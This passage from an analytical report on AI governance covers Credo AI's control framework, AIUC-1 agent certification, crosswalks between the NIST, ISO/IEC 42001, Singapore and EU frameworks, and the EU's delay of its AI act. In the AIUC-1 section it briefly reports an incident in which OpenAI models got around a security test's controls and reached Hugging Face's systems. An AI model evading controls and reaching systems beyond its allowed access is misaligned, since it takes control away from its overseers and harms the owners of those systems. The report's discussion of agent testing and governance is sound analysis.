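The count of 14 seems to be a mistake. The methods section and the appendix list the same 12 requirements, eight for deployers and four for developers. One of these, telling consumers they are dealing with an AI system, appears once for each group. A score of 11 out of 12 would be almost as good as 13 out of 14, so the error hardly affects the result.

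The bigger weakness is that the same team interpreted the law, wrote the controls and decided whether they matched. Broad controls are also easy to match. For instance, the paper pairs the act's impact assessment with a control about effects on employment, the economy, power and culture, and leaves the act's list of what the assessment must contain to the configuration. Still, the test found a real gap, and the paper reports it. Companies would learn more from a test in which outside lawyers matched the controls to several laws.

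### Controls that nobody carries out

Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the framework. They tested the list of risks in interviews with six employees of an AI governance company, and a panel of seven reviewed the guidance. Most of these people were their colleagues. Experts at Credo AI's customers took part in some research sessions, but the researchers did not systematically survey companies that would use the framework.

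The authors also have no measure of how much risk a control removes. They assume that each control reduces the risks it is linked to by more than a negligible amount. A bank that completes four controls against unfair lending can't tell from the UCF whether it has halved the risk or barely changed it. No independent assessor has checked whether a company that completes the controls complies with the law. The authors write that using the UCF doesn't guarantee compliance and that outside evaluation remains critical.

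Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, praises the UCF as the most practical work of its kind but argues that a company can link a control to the right regulation and still leave the control "silently unenforced". In Shariff's main example, a company's rules let a new regional director approve large discounts, but the sales staff keep going to the previous director, and the software may still list that person as the approver. Similarly, a bank's documents could authorize one manager to suspend the credit model while the engineers take orders from another. Shariff is promoting a rival method and has not yet tested it, but the objection doesn't depend on that method.

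Credo AI's reviewers can catch some of these failures when they check the evidence, but an uploaded policy shows only that the policy exists. Credo AI's *Enterprise Agent Governance* acknowledges a "policy to enforcement gap" for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. To address this gap, the company has Agent Governor, which is still in research preview and is meant to turn policies into rules that can block an agent's actions as it works. That could help with controls that software can enforce, but many controls depend on what managers and staff do.

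### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

On 22 September 2026 Credo AI announced that it had added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to its platform. The announcement opens with a recent incident in which OpenAI's models got around the controls on a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the standard, which builds on the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, among others. According to Schellman, an auditing firm that works with AIUC, certification tests an agent against thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, these tests measure what an agent does. They are closer to the "report card" for each system that Singh described to the Senate, although she wanted companies to disclose the results.

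AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman provides the independent audit. The software architecture site arc42 cautions in *AIUC-1* that the standard is the commercial initiative of one small company. ISO standards, by contrast, go through national standards bodies. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The standard is gaining some institutional support, however. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents.

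### Evidence on customers' results

The main result Credo AI claims is a 60% reduction in manual governance work. As support, its product page quotes an unnamed executive at a large financial company who says that "governance friction" fell by that amount. In August 2025, Credo AI had given the same figure for the reduction in "manual effort" among clients of its advisory service. It didn't explain in either place how the reduction was measured.

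The case studies contain more detail but few numbers. According to the OECD catalogue, a reinsurance company assessed its models faster after switching from Excel to Credo AI. In another entry, a recruitment start-up used a Policy Pack to produce the bias audit that New York's hiring law requires. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue. The most candid entry, published with a UK government department, covers a facial recognition company. According to that entry, the test photographs varied too little in quality and did not account for how faces change with age. The company's fairness results may therefore not hold in ordinary use. Credo AI has also published a case study of Mastercard, which had hundreds of possible uses for generative AI and expected manual checks to slow it down.

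The best outside assessment is from Forrester, a research firm that compared ten vendors in 2025. It gave Credo AI the highest possible score on 12 criteria, including policy management and compliance audits, according to Credo AI. This is good evidence that the product compares well with its competitors. But Forrester was rating vendors, and a well-designed product can still fail to prevent harm if customers use it badly. The claim that the platform saves time is plausible, especially for companies that used to rely on spreadsheets, but nobody outside Credo AI appears to have published a comparison of its customers with similar companies on hours worked, audit results or number of AI incidents.

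## How far frameworks can be aligned across jurisdictions

A bank that lends in several countries may have to convince a different regulator in each one that its credit model is fair. Singh proposes standards that are "globally interoperable". In her Senate statement, she called for "industry-driven and consensus-led global standards" for evaluating AI, drawn up by ISO, NIST and the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards. A test that followed such a standard would mean the same thing everywhere. She also wanted the standards to allow for the limited resources of smaller firms.

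Singh urged the government to fund the Commerce Department's work on a common taxonomy of AI risks, as groundwork for aligning frameworks. This is sensible, because two countries can hardly accept each other's risk assessments if they count different things as risks.

Singh lists NIST among international standard-setting organisations, but it is a US government agency, and its framework becomes global only if other countries adopt it. She also told the senators that any government that helps set transparency requirements early will gain a competitive advantage. If she is right, each country has a reason to promote its own standard before the others do, which makes it harder to agree on a common standard.

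Credo AI has made a related claim that ISO/IEC 42001 helps companies harmonise compliance across jurisdictions. The standard isn't tied to any country's law, so a bank can run the same management system in all its offices. This harmonises the bank's procedures but doesn't oblige any regulator to accept them.

### How governments align frameworks

Official bodies usually align frameworks through crosswalks. In May 2025, NIST (2025) published one that links its Generative AI Profile to AI Verify. AI Verify is a testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that covers eleven principles, including safety and fairness.

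One row pairs "MS-2.11-002" with "Fairness 7.2.1". The first code refers to the second suggested action under the Measure function's item 2.11, which covers fairness and bias. The second refers to an entry under AI Verify's fairness principle. If the bank had a chatbot for customers' questions about loans and had already tested it for bias under the NIST profile, its staff could use this row to see where those tests might be useful in the Singapore framework.

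The row contains only the codes, so a reader can't tell from it whether the two entries call for the same tests or whether one is broader. Other rows show that the matches can be loose. Thirteen NIST actions from Govern, Map and Measure are all matched to a single AI Verify entry, Accountability 9.1.1. A company that has satisfied that entry has probably not carried out all thirteen actions. Because both texts are recommendations, neither government had to decide whether a match was close enough to satisfy a law.

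Some kinds of alignment have legal force. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes incorporation by reference, in which a law cites an existing standard instead of setting its own technical rules. Trade agreements can push countries toward this practice. According to the same paper, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada requires its members to base domestic regulations on international standards.

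Faveri and colleagues don't want every country to adopt the same law, and they call attempts to impose consistency from above "naïve at best". Their model is the shipping container. Countries differ on speed limits, which side of the road lorries drive on and what a container may hold, but trade flows as long as no country requires a container that won't fit on other countries' ships and trains. For the bank, the equivalent would be a file on its credit model whose contents every regulator had agreed to read. The report admits that the comparison has limits. Anyone can measure a container, but regulators who read the same file may still disagree about whether the model is fair.

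### What fragmentation costs

Faveri and colleagues cite datasets of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and more than 200 American laws and regulations. Most of the standards will be irrelevant to any one company, but it still has to work out which ones matter. The report says firms are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check that they have followed them.

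The report argues that this confusion favours large firms, because they can afford to build different systems for different markets. Its main example is mobile phones in the 1990s and early 2000s, when networks used two incompatible standards, GSM and CDMA. Companies such as Nokia and Qualcomm could cope, but small handset makers could not afford to support both. The report also cites an estimate by Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of Pacific economies, that effective digital trade rules increase digital trade by 11% to 44% in successive years.

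Phone makers faced a technical incompatibility, and the trade estimate covers digital commerce in general, so neither example measures what it costs a company to follow several sets of AI rules. They make it plausible that fragmentation hurts small firms, as Singh would expect, but don't show how much. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google would save money if rules were more alike. But Google has no obvious reason to want a finding that fragmentation protects large companies from competition.

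### One credit model under three frameworks

The most serious objection to relying on crosswalks comes from Dhiman's comparison of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, which argues that the three texts differ in ways that no table of matching clauses can remove. They differ in legal force, in what they govern and in their criteria for what is risky. The EU decides what is risky in advance, mainly from a list of uses, whereas NIST asks the organisation to measure risk continually and in context.

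Dhiman uses credit scoring as an example. Suppose a bank has built its own model and already assembled the evidence in the first column below. The rest of the table follows Dhiman's mapping.

| Evidence the bank has | Where it counts in the NIST AI RMF | Where it counts in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the EU AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Map and Measure | Risk and impact assessments | A risk management system for this model, and an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights |
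| Data records and bias tests | Map and Measure | Controls on data | Data that meet the act's own quality and governance rules |
| Model documentation and decision logs | Accountability and transparency | Documented information | Technical documentation and logs for this model |
| Procedure for human review | Govern | Controls on oversight | Human oversight designed into this model |
| Monitoring results and incident records | Manage | Evaluation and improvement | Monitoring after launch, and reports of serious incidents |

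The bank could run one bias test and use the results in all three columns, but it could not reuse one framework's conclusion under another. Suppose the test finds only small differences between groups, and a loan officer reviews every refusal. Under the NIST AI RMF, the bank could reasonably rate the remaining risk as low and focus its effort elsewhere. Under EU law, the model would still be high-risk because judging creditworthiness is on the list of high-risk uses. The bank would therefore need a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the act's requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't replace that check, and Dhiman calls it "a category error with liability consequences" to treat the certificate as proof of compliance with the law.

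The results can also differ in the other direction. A tool that picks which customers see advertisements for cheap loans is probably not on the EU's list, but a bank that studied it in context might find that it hides the best offers from one group. A crosswalk that pairs one framework's "risk assessment" with another's would conceal both differences.

The shared evidence is still useful when the verdicts differ, and Dhiman recommends that companies keep a single set of controls and records for all three texts. Suppose each of *n* frameworks would take *H* hours of work on its own, and a share *s* of that work is common to all of them. Separate programmes would take *nH* hours. Doing the common work once would reduce this to *sH* + *n*(1 − *s*)*H* hours, saving a fraction *s*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the total. If 60% of the work is common to three frameworks, a company could save 40% of the hours.

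Nobody seems to know the real value of *s*. Dhiman leaves future research to measure how much duplicated work a shared system removes, and Credo AI's UCF, which has the same aim, comes with no such measurement. The formula also omits the cost of checking that the matches are sound, which is hardest on small firms without their own lawyers. When *n* is 1, the saving is zero, so a small company that faces a single framework gains nothing until it expands.

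This is enough to support the modest version of Singh's case, that common standards remove "some of the guesswork". Legislators or regulators would have to agree to the more ambitious version, in which compliance in one country counts as compliance in another.

### The EU delays its law to wait for standards

In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's main duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit models, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the official text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

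The lawmakers' two main reasons were that neither national authorities nor the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were ready. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were writing those standards at the European Commission's request. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, their first deadline was April 2025, and the Commission later moved it to August 2026, the month the duties were to begin.

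No other official text supports Singh's diagnosis as directly. The lawmakers concluded that the lack of standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that applying the rules on schedule risked raising costs significantly. They also warned that without timely standards and guidance, member states might interpret the law differently. If 27 countries that share a statute need common standards to apply it consistently, countries with separate statutes probably need them more.

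The delay also shows that when a law depends on standards, a slow committee can in effect hold up what elected legislators have passed. Loan applicants must wait another sixteen months for the act's protections. A model already on the market when the act's duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly.

Singh proposed a grace period for companies that tested their systems in a sandbox supervised by a regulator. The EU has given every provider of a high-risk system a longer grace period, without making testing a condition. The same law gives member states until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, according to the Council of the EU's statement on its adoption, *Artificial Intelligence*.

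### Europe writes its own version

The first European standard written to support the act, EN 18286, appeared in the same month as the postponement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for the quality management systems of AI system providers. The tracking site Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision.

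The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the act and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Dhiman, writing before October, described this link between standards and law as still missing, but one part of it now exists.

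EN 18286 covers only a limited part of the act. According to EVS, Estonia's standards body, it mainly helps with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The bank could follow it and still have no presumption that its credit model is accurate or its data are sound. The standard on risk management was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a catalogue entry for the draft standard on logging, lists publication for May 2027, about six months before the bank's duties begin.

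EN 18286 complicates Credo AI's claim about ISO/IEC 42001. Europe wrote its own standard for "EU AI Act regulatory purposes" even though the international standard on managing AI had been available for two and a half years. It had good reason to, because a standard that creates a legal presumption must follow the duties in the statute, which a general management standard doesn't have to do. A bank certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse many of its procedures, such as internal audits and document control, but its certificate doesn't give it the presumption. Faveri and colleagues found that the European bodies and ISO/IEC were working together less than before, which they attributed to geopolitics. If that continues, the two sets of standards may diverge further.

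The rush to finish has also made it harder for standards to be "consensus-led", as Singh's formula requires. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which a draft that does well in its first round of comments can skip the final vote, with any remaining comments left for the next edition. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is. Small firms can least afford to send staff to committee meetings, so they have the most to lose if committees stop considering comments early.

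### Colorado replaces its AI act

Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024, went further than any crosswalk. Dhiman reports that it recognised the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, an argument that can defeat a claim even if the alleged facts are true. This was the kind of regulatory interoperability Singh wants, because a bank accused under the act could have cited work it had done to meet an international standard, and the court would have had to consider it.

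Colorado's act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and companies that used AI for important decisions had to assess the AI's impact every year. Faveri and colleagues describe how industry representatives tried to weaken or repeal the act and how the state delayed its start until June 2026. According to Dhiman, Colorado repealed and replaced it in 2026.

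The repeal shows how fragile this kind of recognition is. A company can spend years building a management system around a standard, and a legislature can change the legal value of that work in a single session. The repeal isn't evidence that the defence was a bad idea, since the complaints they describe came from companies that the clause would have helped. Companies that adopted either framework mainly for the defence now need to check what the new statute offers them. Those that adopted one to manage their risks or satisfy customers have lost much less. Credo AI chose this act to test the UCF, and its controls are still usable, but somebody has to match them to the new law.

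### A standards body run by AI companies

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for AI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the funding.

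The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to press reports cited by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. The Information, which broke the story in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, reported that they hoped to launch the authority at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

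The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Singh has asked for much of this. Three companies can also agree on a test faster than dozens of national delegations, and a test they shared could spread quickly because people use their models worldwide.

In other respects the plan is far from the international consensus and federal regulator she wanted. Three large American companies would write the rules for their own products, and nobody has said how the companies would enforce them. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has his own interest in the matter, but he raised a fair question about who gets to take part. For example, even technically sound tests could shut out smaller developers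 if running them took very large amounts of computing power.

The plan would also not solve the bank's problem. The new standards would cover the most powerful general models, but a credit model is usually a much smaller system built for one purpose. Even for the models the plan did cover, a certificate from a private American body would have no legal effect in the EU or Singapore unless those governments chose to recognise it, and they may prefer to keep control themselves. Stan reports that in the same month, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.
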